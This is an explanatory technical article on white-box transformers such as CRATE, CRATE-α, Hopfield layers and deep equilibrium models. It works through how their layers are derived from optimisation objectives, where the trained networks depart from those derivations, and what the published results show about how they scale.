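# Scaling white-box transformers: mathematical transparency and training stability

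## What is a white-box transformer, and what could its transparency cost?

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of items, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, into vectors it can use to make predictions. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Researchers arrived at the design mostly by trying different arrangements of layers and keeping the ones that worked, and they still disagree about what some of those layers compute. To build a white-box transformer, researchers first write down a calculation, such as lowering an energy, compressing data or inferring hidden variables, and then make each layer one step of it. The finished network resembles an ordinary transformer, but its layers have a mathematical reason for their form.

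In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) call the transformers they built "white-box". They use the term for a network in which the motivation and structure of each layer are well understood, because each layer approximates a small improvement in a stated objective. A network can meet this definition and still contain features that no one can interpret.

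The derivation may also have a drawback. Kuang, Wu and Tu (2026), in *Scaling Probabilistic Transformer via Efficient Cross-Scale Hyperparameter Transfer*, hold that mathematical transparency often makes networks harder to optimise as they grow. Judging that claim requires being clear about what "transparency" means and what exactly gets harder.

### The ordinary transformer block

A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are roughly words in text and small patches in images. Each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The network passes all the vectors through a stack of blocks with the same layout. In a standard transformer, each block has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

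Attention is the part of the block in which tokens exchange information. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's vector. Multiplying one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how much the second token matters to the first. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the first token receives the weighted average of all the values. The whole operation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V, where the matrices Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of a key. If a token's scores against three others, divided by √d_k, are 2, 0 and 0, softmax gives a weight of about 0.79 to the first and 0.11 to each of the rest. Several such calculations, called heads, run in parallel with different learned weights.

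A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) follows attention. It is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. The block also has residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input, so that the layer adjusts the token vectors instead of replacing them. Normalisation rescales each vector to a standard size, which keeps the numbers from growing or shrinking out of control across dozens of blocks.

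The residual connection suggests a mathematical interpretation of the transformer, because an iterative algorithm also repeatedly adds a correction to its current guess. If someone can find an algorithm whose correction looks like attention followed by an MLP, then a stack of transformer blocks can be read as a run of that algorithm.

### Training loss and objective

Two different quantities go down in a white-box transformer, at different times and by different means.

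The training loss measures how badly the network predicts. For a language model, it is large when the network gives a low probability to the word that comes next in the text. Training changes the weights to lower the average loss over many examples, and the weights stay fixed after training ends.

The objective, which some authors call an energy, is a function of the token vectors inside the network. The forward pass, meaning the journey of one input through the layers, is meant to lower it by changing those vectors while the weights stay fixed. (Some authors write their objective as a quantity to raise. Flipping the sign makes the two conventions the same.)

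A one-number example shows how the two fit together. Let the internal state be a single number z, and let the objective be ½(z − a)², which is smallest when z equals a. One step of gradient descent, which moves z in the direction that lowers the objective, replaces z by z − η(z − a), where η is the step size. If z starts at 0, with a = 4 and η = 0.5, three steps take it to 2, then 3, then 3.5. If each step is a layer, this is a three-layer network in which every layer halves the distance to a. Training changes only a, adjusting it until the last layer's output is useful for prediction.

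This construction is called unrolled optimisation. In the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) argue that it explains most successful architectures, including transformers, as algorithms that compress data a little more at each layer. Whether or not that is right about ordinary transformers, even in a network designed this way, the prediction loss is separate from the objective and has no term that rewards the layers for lowering it. A white-box network can therefore predict well while its layers do something other than what the derivation describes, and checking whether they follow it requires measuring the objective at each layer.

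### Four families

Most of the work falls into four groups, which differ in the calculation that the forward pass carries out.

The best-known compression-based model is CRATE, short for Coding-RATE transformer, from Yu and colleagues. Its attention layer is an approximate gradient step that reduces the number of bits needed to encode the tokens. The layer that replaces the MLP makes the tokens sparse, so that most entries of each vector are zero. CRATE followed ReduNet, which was built on a related objective but, by the same group's account, had not produced competitive results on real tasks at scale.

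Energy-based models go back to Hopfield networks, a 1982 model of memory in which a partial or damaged pattern moves towards a stored one in steps that lower an energy. In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020), Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues found an energy for which one such step has the form of attention. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) makes clear that the match is exact only for a single head without learned projections. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) extends the idea by treating both the attention and the MLP of a standard transformer as steps that lower an energy.

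A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) has one layer, and its output is that layer's fixed point, the value that stops changing when the layer is applied repeatedly. In *Deep Equilibrium Models*, Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) used a numerical solver to find this point without running through all the repetitions. One of their two versions used a transformer block as the layer.

The fourth family treats reading a sentence as a probability problem. The Probabilistic Transformer, which Wu and Tu introduced in 2023, assigns each word a hidden label and a hidden link to another word. It estimates both by mean-field variational inference, a standard method that approximates a complicated joint distribution with many simple ones and updates them in turn. These updates resemble the layers of a transformer.

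DEQs differ from the rest of this group because their equation specifies where the calculation ends, but not why that should be a good place to end. The equation is z* = f(z*, x), where x is the input, f the layer and z* the output. Dai and Du (2026) explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that if the layer is a gradient step on some energy, its fixed points are exactly the points where the energy is flat, and the forward pass is a search for a minimum. A general layer is not such a step. The Jacobian of a gradient, the table of how strongly each output number responds to each input number, has to be symmetric, so the first output must respond to the second input exactly as the second output responds to the first input. An arbitrary attention layer with an MLP need not meet this condition. A general layer may also have no fixed point, or more than one.

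The solver in a standard DEQ reduces the gap between f(z, x) and z, but that gap only measures how far the calculation is from finishing. The model is therefore transparent in a weaker sense than CRATE or a Hopfield network. Bai and colleagues presented the DEQ's independence from any particular kind of layer as a strength, and it was one for their purpose of saving memory during training.

### Three meanings of transparency

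The case of DEQs already separates two properties that the word "transparency" tends to run together, and there is a third.

Yu and colleagues call CRATE a white box mainly because each layer has a known purpose, either compressing its input or making the result sparse. Researchers can still disagree about what counts as a known purpose. Some have started from a popular architecture and worked backwards to an objective that its layers would lower. Yu and colleagues object that objectives found this way are usually too complicated for anyone to interpret, so having a formula for a layer hardly explains its purpose. The objection is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement of what is simple enough to understand, and their own objective takes several pages to set up.

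Knowing the purpose of each layer does not guarantee that the calculation converges. In the one-number example above, each layer's purpose is plain, but with a step size of 2.5 instead of 0.5 the state goes from 0 to 10, then to −5, then to 17.5, getting further from its target with every layer. Ramsauer and colleagues do prove that repeated updates bring the energy to its value at some stationary point, which may be a local minimum or a saddle (a point that is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others). Their theorem covers the same update repeated with the same stored patterns. A transformer applies each attention layer once and then moves on to a layer with different weights, and therefore a different energy, so the proof does not cover the stack as a whole. They show separately, for single layers, that one update is typically enough when the stored patterns are well separated.

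Most readers outside the field probably expect a "white box" to have features that people can understand. A network can have such features without being derived from an objective. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes the ParityTransformer, a network at the scale of GPT-2 (a language model that OpenAI released in 2019) whose internal bottlenecks force its computation through features intended to be interpretable. The paper reports a "modest interpretability tax", meaning a small loss of performance. CRATE's developers also report that their network is easier to interpret than an ordinary vision transformer, but this is an experimental finding about trained networks and does not follow from the derivation. A layer can compress its tokens into a set of subspaces without any of those subspaces corresponding to something people can name, such as fur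 or wheels.

### Three ways for scaling to go wrong

"Harder to scale" is just as loose a phrase. At least three different troubles go under it, and they call for different remedies.

Training instability means the training run itself breaks down. The loss jumps or climbs without limit or, in a DEQ, the solver stops finding the fixed point. Microphone feedback builds up in a similar way, with the sound getting louder each time it passes from the loudspeaker back into the microphone.

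Hyperparameters are the numbers people choose before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. A model is sensitive to them when small changes in these numbers spoil the result. Sensitivity is a bigger problem when the best values for a small model are wrong for a large one. The large model can still work well, but finding its settings takes trials, and each trial means training a large model. Kuang and colleagues count six hyperparameters in the Probabilistic Transformer that ordinary transformers do not have.

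A capacity ceiling is less obvious. Training runs smoothly and the settings are fine, but the larger model is hardly better than the smaller one. If part of the design is a bottleneck, enlarging the rest of the model does little, and tuning won't change that.

Poor tuning and instability are easy to confuse, because too high a learning rate can make a sound model diverge. If training fails at one setting but succeeds at another, the problem is tuning. If it fails across the whole range of reasonable settings, the model is better described as unstable. A ceiling can be identified only after a proper search at each model size, since a large model with badly chosen settings also looks like one that has stopped improving. A report that a white-box network "did not scale" is therefore evidence about stability only if it includes the settings tried at each size and their results.

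### The claim and where it comes from

The claim examined here comes from the related-work section of the paper by Kuang and colleagues: "Endowing neural networks with mathematical transparency often introduces optimization bottlenecks at scale." Their examples are DEQs and continuous Hopfield networks, which they say have sound theoretical guarantees but are sensitive to hyperparameters and unstable when scaled. They add that the usual fixes are empirical regularisations (penalties or constraints adopted because they work), which weaken the model's white-box character. They credit CRATE-α, an enlarged CRATE from 2024, with scaling successfully, but through architectural changes and without a general rule for choosing settings at each size.

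Kuang and colleagues support both claims with citations, the one about a drawback of transparency and the one about the drawback of remedying it, but they measured neither effect. Their experiments concern only the Probabilistic Transformer, which they compared with two other language models at sizes of up to 0.4 billion parameters. They did not train a DEQ, Hopfield network or CRATE.

The cited papers give only thin support for the word "often". Ramsauer and colleagues tested their Hopfield layers on small classification problems, immune-system data and drug design, and they analysed BERT models (a family of language models from Google) that others had already trained. They did not enlarge a Hopfield network step by step in their main experiments, and they reported no instability from size. The original DEQ paper gives more mixed evidence. Bai and colleagues found that their solver needed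 more and more steps as training went on, which is a warning sign. But their language-modelling results matched or slightly beat those of ordinary networks of similar size, and they reported no sensitivity to how the initial weights were set. Later work on DEQs may provide stronger support.

Ordinary transformers also need new settings as they grow. Kuang and colleagues adapt Maximal Update Parametrization (μP), a set of rules for scaling initial weights and learning rates so that settings tuned on a small network work for a large one. Its inventors devised it for "black-box" networks, which have the same problem. Evidence that a white-box model needs retuning at a larger size is therefore not yet evidence that its transparency is the cause. Showing that would require training an ordinary transformer of the same size on the same data, with equal care over its settings, and finding that it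 has less trouble.

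## How is a transformer layer derived from a compression objective?

CRATE is a good place to start testing the claim because its developers published the full derivation of a working layer from an objective. Following the derivation also shows where the trained network departs from it. How well CRATE scales can be attributed to its derivation only to the extent that the trained layers still implement it.

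### The objective

Yu and colleagues begin by specifying how the token vectors should end up distributed. Each token should be close to one of a few subspaces. A subspace is a flat set through the origin, such as a line or a plane inside a space of several hundred dimensions. Tokens should follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution within their subspace, and the subspaces should point in clearly different directions.

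They measure progress towards this target with the coding rate, an estimate of how many bits it takes to store the tokens to a given precision. Write the N tokens as the columns of a matrix Z with d rows. The coding rate is

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/(Nε²)) ZᵀZ),

where ε is the permitted error and I is the identity matrix. The determinant multiplies together one factor for each independent direction in which the tokens vary, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Tokens that vary in many directions therefore cost more to store than tokens strung out along one line. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits.

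A second rate, R^c, gives the cost of the same tokens when the code can make use of the subspaces. Let Uₖ be a matrix whose p columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning subspace k, so that UₖᵀZ holds the tokens' coordinates inside it. Adding up the rates of these projections over all K subspaces gives

R^c(Z; U) = ½ Σₖ log det(I + γGₖ), with Gₖ = (UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ) and γ = p/(Nε²).

Each entry of Gₖ is the inner product of two projected tokens, which measures how similar they are inside subspace k.

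The network should maximize the sparse rate reduction, R(Z) − R^c(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀, where ‖Z‖₀ counts the non-zero entries of Z and λ sets how heavily they are penalized. Making R^c small is not enough on its own, since setting every token to zero would achieve it. The R term counteracts this because it is larger when the tokens are spread out overall. For example, take two tokens of length 1 in a plane, with the two axes as the subspaces and ε = 1. If both tokens lie on the same axis, R − R^c is about 0.20 nats. If they lie on different axes, it is about 0.29 nats.

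The sparsity term penalises non-zero entries, which favours subspaces that line up with the coordinate axes. The two rates alone can't create this preference because, as Yu and colleagues point out in the longer of their two papers on CRATE, rotating the tokens and the subspaces together changes neither rate.

### From a gradient step to attention

Improving all three terms at once takes a lot of computation, so each CRATE layer improves R^c in its attention block and the other two terms in the block that replaces the MLP.

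The exact gradient of R^c is

∇R^c = γ Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ(I + γGₖ)⁻¹.

Multiplying by the inverse leaves the part of each projected token that a regularised linear regression on the other tokens does not predict. A gradient step subtracts a little of this part, so the tokens take fewer bits to store together.

Computing the gradient takes one matrix inverse per subspace in every layer, a cost that had already held back the earlier ReduNet. Yu and colleagues avoid it with the matrix version of 1/(1 + x) ≈ 1 − x, putting I − γGₖ in place of the inverse. The gradient then splits into two parts:

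∇R^c ≈ γ Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ − γ² Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZGₖ.

The negative term already resembles attention. Gₖ contains a similarity score for every pair of tokens, and multiplying UₖᵀZ by Gₖ mixes the projected tokens according to those scores. Only the softmax is missing. Yu and colleagues add it by hand because a token should be compressed together with tokens from its own subspace, and softmax turns the similarities into something like probabilities of membership.

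If the subspaces together fill the whole space, the other part of the gradient is roughly γZ. A step of size κ then becomes

Z_new = (1 − κγ)Z + κγ² Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ softmax(Gₖ).

This is multi-head attention with a residual connection, and each head corresponds to one subspace. An ordinary head learns separate matrices for queries, keys and values, but here Uₖᵀ serves as all three, and its transpose maps the result back into the full space.

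The softmax does not approximate Gₖ in the usual sense, because entries of Gₖ can be negative or very large, which softmax weights cannot be, and the two do not approach each other in any limit that the derivation uses. Yu and colleagues do derive a softmax from probability theory in a related calculation. If a single token z is a point from one of the subspaces plus Gaussian noise of size σ, the best estimate of the clean point is approximately a weighted average of the token's projections onto the subspaces, with weights given by a softmax of ‖Uₖᵀz‖²/(2σ²). This softmax runs over subspaces, whereas the one in the attention block runs over tokens, so the calculation supports the general shape of the block but does not derive its exact form.

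### Sparse coding in place of the MLP

The remaining terms, R(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀, reward tokens that are both spread out and sparse. The gradient of R contains another matrix inverse that is slow to compute. To avoid it, Yu and colleagues introduce a dictionary D, a square matrix whose columns serve as building blocks, and look for a sparse code that reproduces the tokens when multiplied by D. They assume the columns of D are nearly perpendicular unit vectors, in which case the code has about the same coding rate R as the tokens it replaces. The block therefore includes no step to increase R. It makes the tokens sparser and relies on the assumption about D to keep R about the same.

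Two simplifications make the search for a sparse code manageable. The sum of absolute values stands in for the count of non-zero entries, and the code may not contain negative numbers. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), a standard method for such problems, approaches the solution in repeated small steps. CRATE takes just one of them:

Z_next = ReLU(Z + ηDᵀ(Z − DZ) − ηλ).

Z is now the output of the attention block, η is a step size, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. When the columns of D are perpendicular and have unit length, the expression becomes ReLU((1 − η)Z + ηDᵀZ − ηλ). With the published defaults of η = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the block moves each token a tenth of the way towards DᵀZ, subtracts 0.01 from every entry and sets any negative entries to zero. Like an MLP, it multiplies each token by learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function, but it has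 far fewer weights.

In an appendix, Yu and colleagues describe the link between this block and the objective as heuristic, and they offer a more careful argument that leads to a similar block. For this argument, they assume that the incoming tokens have unit length and are perpendicular to one another, in which case R is already at its maximum.

In their tests, raising the step size η from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the ImageNet accuracy of a mid-sized CRATE from 70.8% to 66.7%, while lowering it to 0.02 left accuracy almost unchanged at 70.7%. In theory, a layer with η = 0.02 moves only a fiftieth of the way to its target. But training can enlarge D to compensate, so the chosen η is a poor guide to how far a trained layer actually moves.

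### Where the trained layer departs from the derivation

The network that Yu and colleagues trained differs from an exact optimisation of the objective in more than the series and the softmax. The table lists all the differences, including several that appear only in their definition of the finished layer or in their pseudocode.

| Exact calculation | CRATE as built |
|---|---|
| Full inverse (I + γGₖ)⁻¹ | Two terms of a series, I − γGₖ |
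| Similarities Gₖ | Softmax of Gₖ, after dividing the scores by √p |
| Old tokens shrink by the factor 1 − κγ | Old tokens pass through at full size |
| Each head's result returns through its own Uₖ | A freely learned matrix W combines the heads |
| Uₖ and D have perpendicular columns | Ordinary weights, with no constraint that keeps the columns perpendicular |
| R increases | R stays roughly constant, by assumption |
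| Count of non-zero entries | Sum of absolute values, with no negative entries |
| Repeated steps until convergence | One attention step and one ISTA step per layer |
| One set of subspaces and one dictionary | New subspaces and a new dictionary in every layer |
| No rescaling of tokens | Normalisation before each block |

Yu and colleagues justify using new weights in each layer by arguing that every layer changes the distribution of the tokens, so the next layer needs a new model of that distribution. This is sensible, but it means there is no single quantity that all the layers lower, which is also true of a stack of Hopfield layers.

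The learned output matrix W matters more for scaling. Yu and colleagues describe it in their shorter paper as a change for simplicity of implementation, but in the longer one they report that it "largely speeds up the model training and optimization". This is direct evidence that following the derivation strictly slowed training. CRATE's developers addressed this by learning the output matrix instead of using the one the derivation had fixed.

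### A worked example

A small example shows what some of these changes do. It has one head with a one-dimensional subspace (p = 1), two tokens that each have a projection of 2 onto that subspace, ε = 1 and κ = 1. Then γ = ½, and R^c is ½ log(1 + ½(2² + 2²)) = ½ log 5, or about 0.80 nats.

The inverse in the exact gradient divides each projection by 5, so the gradient is ½ × 2/5 = 0.2. Each projection falls to 1.8, and R^c falls to about 0.72.

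The layer as built, however, raises R^c in the example. *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CRATE-α, writes the attention step as the old tokens plus κγ times the attention output, and presents it as an approximate descent step on R^c. The two tokens in the example are identical, so softmax gives each a weight of ½ and their average is 2. Adding κγ = ½ times this average to the old value gives 3, and R^c rises to ½ log 10, or about 1.15.

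The next table adds the intermediate stages of the derivation. It also repeats the calculation for projections of 1, because a projection of 2 violates Yu and colleagues' assumption that tokens have length 1.

| Update | Projection, from 2 | R^c, from 0.80 | Projection, from 1 | R^c, from 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient step | 1.8 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Series only, no softmax | 5 | 1.63 | 1 | 0.35 |
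| Series and softmax, old token shrunk | 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Series and softmax, old token at full size | 3 | 1.15 | 1.5 | 0.59 |

The series is inaccurate here because 1/(1 + x) ≈ 1 − x holds only for small x. With projections of 2, x is 4, and the approximation gives −3 instead of 0.2. Softmax limits the effect of this error by keeping the weights from growing with the length of the tokens. The complete update in the original derivation also shrinks the old token, and it lowers R^c, so the rise in R^c comes from leaving out the shrinkage. When the projections are 1, the complete update also matches the exact step, but this is a coincidence of the numbers used here.

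That omission may matter less than it appears from the table. The update without shrinkage gives 3, twice the full update's 1.5. More generally, as long as κγ is below 1, the full update is a scaled-down copy of one that leaves the old token unshrunk and adds a larger multiple of the attention output. CRATE normalises the tokens before the ISTA block, which removes any difference in overall length. Without shrinkage, the ISTA block therefore receives the same directions as it would from a full update with some other step size.

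A layer can compress tokens in the sense its designers intended, by turning them towards each other, even when the raw value of R^c rises. In one small example, two tokens of length 1 lie at right angles in a plane, a single head covers the plane, and ε = 1. Adding the attention output at full strength lengthens the tokens, which raises R^c from 0.69 to 1.38. But attention also turns them towards each other, so when they are rescaled to length 1, R^c is 0.68, slightly less than at the start.

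A learned W removes even that assurance. If the output stays within the subspace, W acts in the first example as a single number w, and the new projection is 2 + 2w. R^c falls for any w between −2 and 0 and rises for any positive w. Yang and colleagues fix w at ½ in their written form of the layer. Training can give w either sign, and in a network with several heads W can also send one head's output into another head's subspace. A learned W might therefore restore the decrease in R^c or eliminate it, and finding out which requires measuring trained networks.

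### Do the trained layers lower the objective?

Yu and colleagues passed 1,000 ImageNet images through trained CRATE models and measured R^c after each attention block and the share of non-zero entries after each ISTA block. Both usually fell from one layer to the next. The share of non-zero entries rose at the last layer, which they attributed to the classifier that follows it. They saw the same pattern at all four model sizes, with deeper models doing better. Untrained models did not optimise these quantities effectively. Training improved both, although the training loss contained no term for either.

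This is good evidence that CRATE's representations become more compact and sparser with depth, but weaker evidence that each block performs the step the derivation assigns to it. R^c at each layer is defined using that layer's own subspaces, so a fall between neighbouring layers reflects changes in both the tokens and the subspaces. The ISTA block and the normalisation also act between one attention output and the next, and either could cause the fall. The plots leave out R, the term meant to prevent collapse, and R^c would also fall if the tokens were losing information.

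Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, tested the attention step alone. They stacked twelve attention updates with no ISTA blocks, used random perpendicular subspaces, and fed in 196 random tokens of 384 entries each. They computed R^c before and after each update, using the same subspaces both times, and found that it rose at every layer.

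Their explanation agrees with the worked example. R^c is a sum of terms ½ log μ, where the μ are the eigenvalues of I + γGₖ and are at least 1. Near 1, log μ is approximately (μ − 1) − ½(μ − 1)². The attention output comes from the squared term alone, which has a minus sign, so gradient descent on it increases μ. The linear term would have counteracted this, but the finished layer omits it. Hu and colleagues present this as a flaw in the derivation, but the derivation in Yu and colleagues' appendix keeps the linear term, as the factor 1 − κγ. Yu and colleagues drop it only when they write down the layer. The criticism is correct for the layer as built without W. But the test lets the tokens grow from layer to layer, which normalisation would prevent in a real CRATE, so it cannot show whether the layers compress tokens of a fixed length.

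Hu and colleagues also trained complete models on the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tracked the whole objective with its sign flipped, so that lower is better. In untrained models, this value fell almost steadily over the first nine of twelve layers and then rose. Training raised it at nearly every layer. Hu and colleagues suggest that an untrained network compresses too much, and that training restores information useful for the task.

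This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who saw compression and sparsity improve with training. The two groups used different data and measured different things, and only Hu and colleagues included R. It is also hard to tell from their total which term changed. They set λ to 0.1, so if half the entries of a 196-by-384 token array are non-zero, the sparsity term as written contributes about 3,800. R^c would reach only about 900 even if all 384 of its relevant eigenvalues were as large as 100. ReLU may therefore cause most of the fall over the first nine layers, and Hu and colleagues suspect it plays a part. Plotting the three terms separately, with the subspaces held fixed across each block and the tokens at a constant length, would do much to settle the matter.

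Yu and colleagues had allowed for such findings, writing that they had made the simplest possible choices, that others could refine the approximations, and that they did not claim an optimal design. This is a fair defence of CRATE as a first attempt. It is less consistent with their description of the network as "fully mathematically interpretable", because a reader who took the attention block for a descent step on R^c would be wrong about how the block affects R^c.

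The objective may still be useful even if the layers do not follow it closely. Hu and colleagues found that, among models trained with different settings, those with a better value of the objective tended to have a smaller gap between training and validation loss. The rank correlation was 0.445 for models of width 384, the highest among the measures they compared. They call the relationship causal, but a correlation is not enough to establish that. Adding the objective to the training loss is a more direct test, and it raised accuracy in every case, by 0.03 to 1.13 percentage points.

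They also compared versions of CRATE that follow the derivation to different degrees. The literal version, which maps each head's result back through its own Uₖ, reached 76.9% on CIFAR-10 and 43.4% on CIFAR-100. Subtracting the attention output instead of adding it, which is meant to make the step lower R^c, reached 81.5% and 55.1%. A version that transposes the output matrix, which has no basis in the derivation, reached 85.5% and 60.6%. CRATE with its learned W did best, at 86.7% and 62.4%.

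Correcting the sign therefore helped, but the two versions with the least justified output matrices did even better. All four used the same initial learning rate in this comparison, so some of the gap may come from tuning. Training instability is a less likely cause. In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues trained the four versions with two settings each for learning rate, batch size, width and dropout, and all 64 models reached the same low training loss. At this small scale, the literal versions could fit the training images but were less accurate on new ones.

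## Why did CRATE stop gaining from size, and what did CRATE-α change?

Yu and colleagues trained CRATE at four sizes on ImageNet-1K, about 1.3 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Accuracy rose with each increase in model size, but the last and largest increase barely improved it.

| Model | Parameters | ImageNet-1K accuracy | Points gained per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
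| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 million | 66.7% | |
| CRATE-Small | 13.1 million | 69.2% | 2.3 |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 million | 70.8% | 2.0 |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 million | 71.3% | 0.3 |

No divergence was reported at any model size, and the hyperparameters were the same throughout. Of the three ways scaling can fail, a capacity ceiling fits this pattern best.

In 2023, Yu and colleagues saw the same numbers as a sign of "promising scaling behavior". They pointed out that enlarging a vision transformer (ViT), the ordinary transformer for images, does not always help either when it is trained only on ImageNet-1K. A year later, Yang and colleagues, including several of CRATE's original developers, described the half-point gain as diminishing returns.

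The ordinary transformer also gained little from size in the original results, although over a lower range of sizes. The larger of the two ViTs has 3.9 times the parameters of the smaller but scores only 0.9 points more (72.4% against 71.5%), which is less than half a point per doubling. The training recipe may have limited both designs. Buchanan and colleagues list a ViT of the same size as the larger one at 79.8% after training for ImageNet-1K classification, about seven points above the figure in the CRATE paper.

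The best CRATE before 2024 was a Base model with smaller image patches, which reached 79.5%, eight points more than CRATE-Large's 71.3%. The plateau was therefore a limit of one design under one set of training conditions. Showing that the design alone caused it would require training CRATE-Base and CRATE-Large on a larger dataset, with settings tuned for each. Yang and colleagues trained a plain CRATE-Base on more data but report no matching CRATE-Large.

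### A dictionary no wider than the tokens

Yang and colleagues traced the problem to the block that replaces the MLP. In CRATE, this block has a single square dictionary, with d² weights for tokens of length d. An ordinary MLP has two matrices of size d by 4d, or 8d² weights in all. In a Base model, where d is 768, the dictionary has about 0.6 million weights per layer and the MLP has 4.7 million.

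They offered this as a possible reason for the gap between CRATE-Base at 70.8% and a ViT-Base at 84.0%, both with 16-pixel patches. That comparison makes CRATE look worse than it should. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in a caption on their project page that CRATE was trained only on ImageNet-1K, while the ViT was first trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images. The ViT also has nearly four times as many parameters. The 13.2-point gap therefore combines the effects of design, data and size.

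The missing weights do not fully explain the plateau either. The dictionary has an eighth of the MLP's weights at every model size, which should lower accuracy at every size but not necessarily stop it from improving as the model grows. CRATE-Large also has almost as many parameters as a ViT-Base, so an overall shortage of parameters is not the cause.

The width of the block is a more plausible cause. The ReLU in CRATE's block acts on d numbers per token, while the nonlinear function in an MLP acts on 4d, so the MLP can detect many more patterns. Yang and colleagues add that a single small step with an orthogonal dictionary may do little to make the tokens sparse. They also cite theoretical work showing that learning an overcomplete dictionary, one with more building blocks than a token has entries, has a favourable optimisation landscape. This is a reason to try wider dictionaries, but the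 result may not carry over to CRATE, which learns its dictionaries through the prediction loss instead of solving the dictionary-learning problem separately.

Yu and colleagues chose a square dictionary to simplify the calculation, though the objective doesn't require one. Buchanan and colleagues explain how this choice follows from taking only one optimisation step per layer. An iterative algorithm gets close to the answer in one step only if it starts close. CRATE uses the token itself as the first guess at its sparse code, so the code must have exactly as many entries as the token. This restriction seems to have limited CRATE, but a designer who takes more steps can make the dictionary wider and still be solving a sparse-coding problem.

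### Three changes to the sparse-coding block

CRATE-α makes the dictionary D four times as wide as the token. For a set of tokens Z arriving from the attention block, it looks for a code A, with no negative entries, that makes

½‖Z − DA‖² + λ‖A‖₁

as small as possible. The first term measures how badly the code reproduces the tokens, and the second is the sparsity penalty from the original block. A token can no longer serve as the first guess because the code is four times as long. The block starts from a code of zeros instead and takes two steps:

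A₁ = ReLU(ηDᵀZ − ηλ)

A₂ = ReLU(A₁ + ηDᵀ(Z − DA₁) − ηλ)

It then multiplies the code by the dictionary, so the output is DA₂.

Extra width helps because a wider dictionary can describe a token with fewer non-zero entries. For example, the token (1, 1) in a plane needs two non-zero entries if the dictionary contains only the two axes, but one is enough if the dictionary also has a unit vector along the diagonal. With λ = 0.1, the best code is then 0 for each axis and about 1.31 for the diagonal.

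However, two steps do not get very far towards that code. With a step size of 0.5, they give 0.44 for each axis and 0.67 for the diagonal, and the axis entries take more than 60 steps to reach zero. Training can produce a dictionary for which two steps work better, but the block still performs only the first two steps of a sparse-coding calculation, and nothing in its construction ensures that they come close to the final code.

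Yang and colleagues also replaced the dictionary in the final multiplication with a separately learned matrix D̂ of the same size, and they added a residual connection. To measure the effects, they trained four versions of the Base model with 32-pixel patches, first on ImageNet-21K and then on ImageNet-1K.

| Version | Output of the block | Weights in the block | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
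| Original CRATE | One ISTA step from Z | d² | 68.5% | |
| Wide dictionary | DA₂ | 4d² | 73.8% | 5.3 |
| Separate decoding dictionary added | D̂A₂ | 8d² | 75.8% | 2.0 |
| Residual connection added | Z + D̂A₂ | 8d² | 76.5% | 0.7 |

The wide dictionary follows from the sparse-coding problem and accounts for about two thirds of the 8-point total gain, but it partly compromises the original objective, which rewards sparse tokens. In CRATE-α, only the code inside the block is sparse, and multiplying it by the dictionary produces tokens that generally aren't. Buchanan and colleagues describe three desirable properties that no design can combine: tokens of the same length at every layer, a wide dictionary, and sparse codes as the output. The original CRATE lacks the wide dictionary, while CRATE-α gives up sparse output and returns a cleaned-up version of the incoming tokens.

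The separate decoding dictionary D̂ does not follow from the sparse-coding problem. The code A₂ describes each token as a combination of the columns of D, so D is the matrix that turns the code back into the token. Replacing D with D̂ is more than a change of coordinates, because D̂ can combine the 4d entries of the code in ways that no linear transformation of DA₂ can reproduce. The learned output matrix W in CRATE's attention block is the same kind of departure.

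The residual connection is also hard to derive. If DA₂ is a good reconstruction of Z, adding Z to it roughly doubles every token and does little else. The addition becomes useful once D̂ can produce a correction instead of a reconstruction. Yang and colleagues intuitively interpret the block as finding sparse patterns in a token and using them to refine it. This interpretation is reasonable, but it also describes an ordinary MLP with a residual connection.

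In their ablation, Yang and colleagues compared four versions of the model, with and without each change, at only one size, Base. Each change made the Base model more accurate, but the results don't show which change, if any, allows a larger model to gain more from its size. Moving to the wide dictionary also quadrupled the number of weights, added a second step, and changed both the starting point and the block's output. The researchers did not test these changes separately.

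In their 2026 textbook, Buchanan and colleagues define CRATE-α by the wide dictionary alone, with DA as the block's output. They note in a footnote that the models in the experiments also had a residual connection and two separate dictionaries, which they credit with "very slight empirical gains". But in the 2024 ablation, these two changes together added 2.7 points, a third of the improvement and more than five times what the original CRATE gained between Base and Large. The textbook's version follows the derivation more closely than the network that produced the published results does.

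### How close is the new block to an MLP?

If the second sparse-coding step is removed, the CRATE-α block becomes

Z_next = Z + D̂ ReLU(ηDᵀZ − ηλ).

An MLP with a residual connection computes Z + W₂σ(W₁ᵀZ), where σ is a nonlinear function. The two formulas are the same when W₁ = ηD, W₂ = D̂ and σ is a ReLU with a fixed threshold. Both have 8d² weights.

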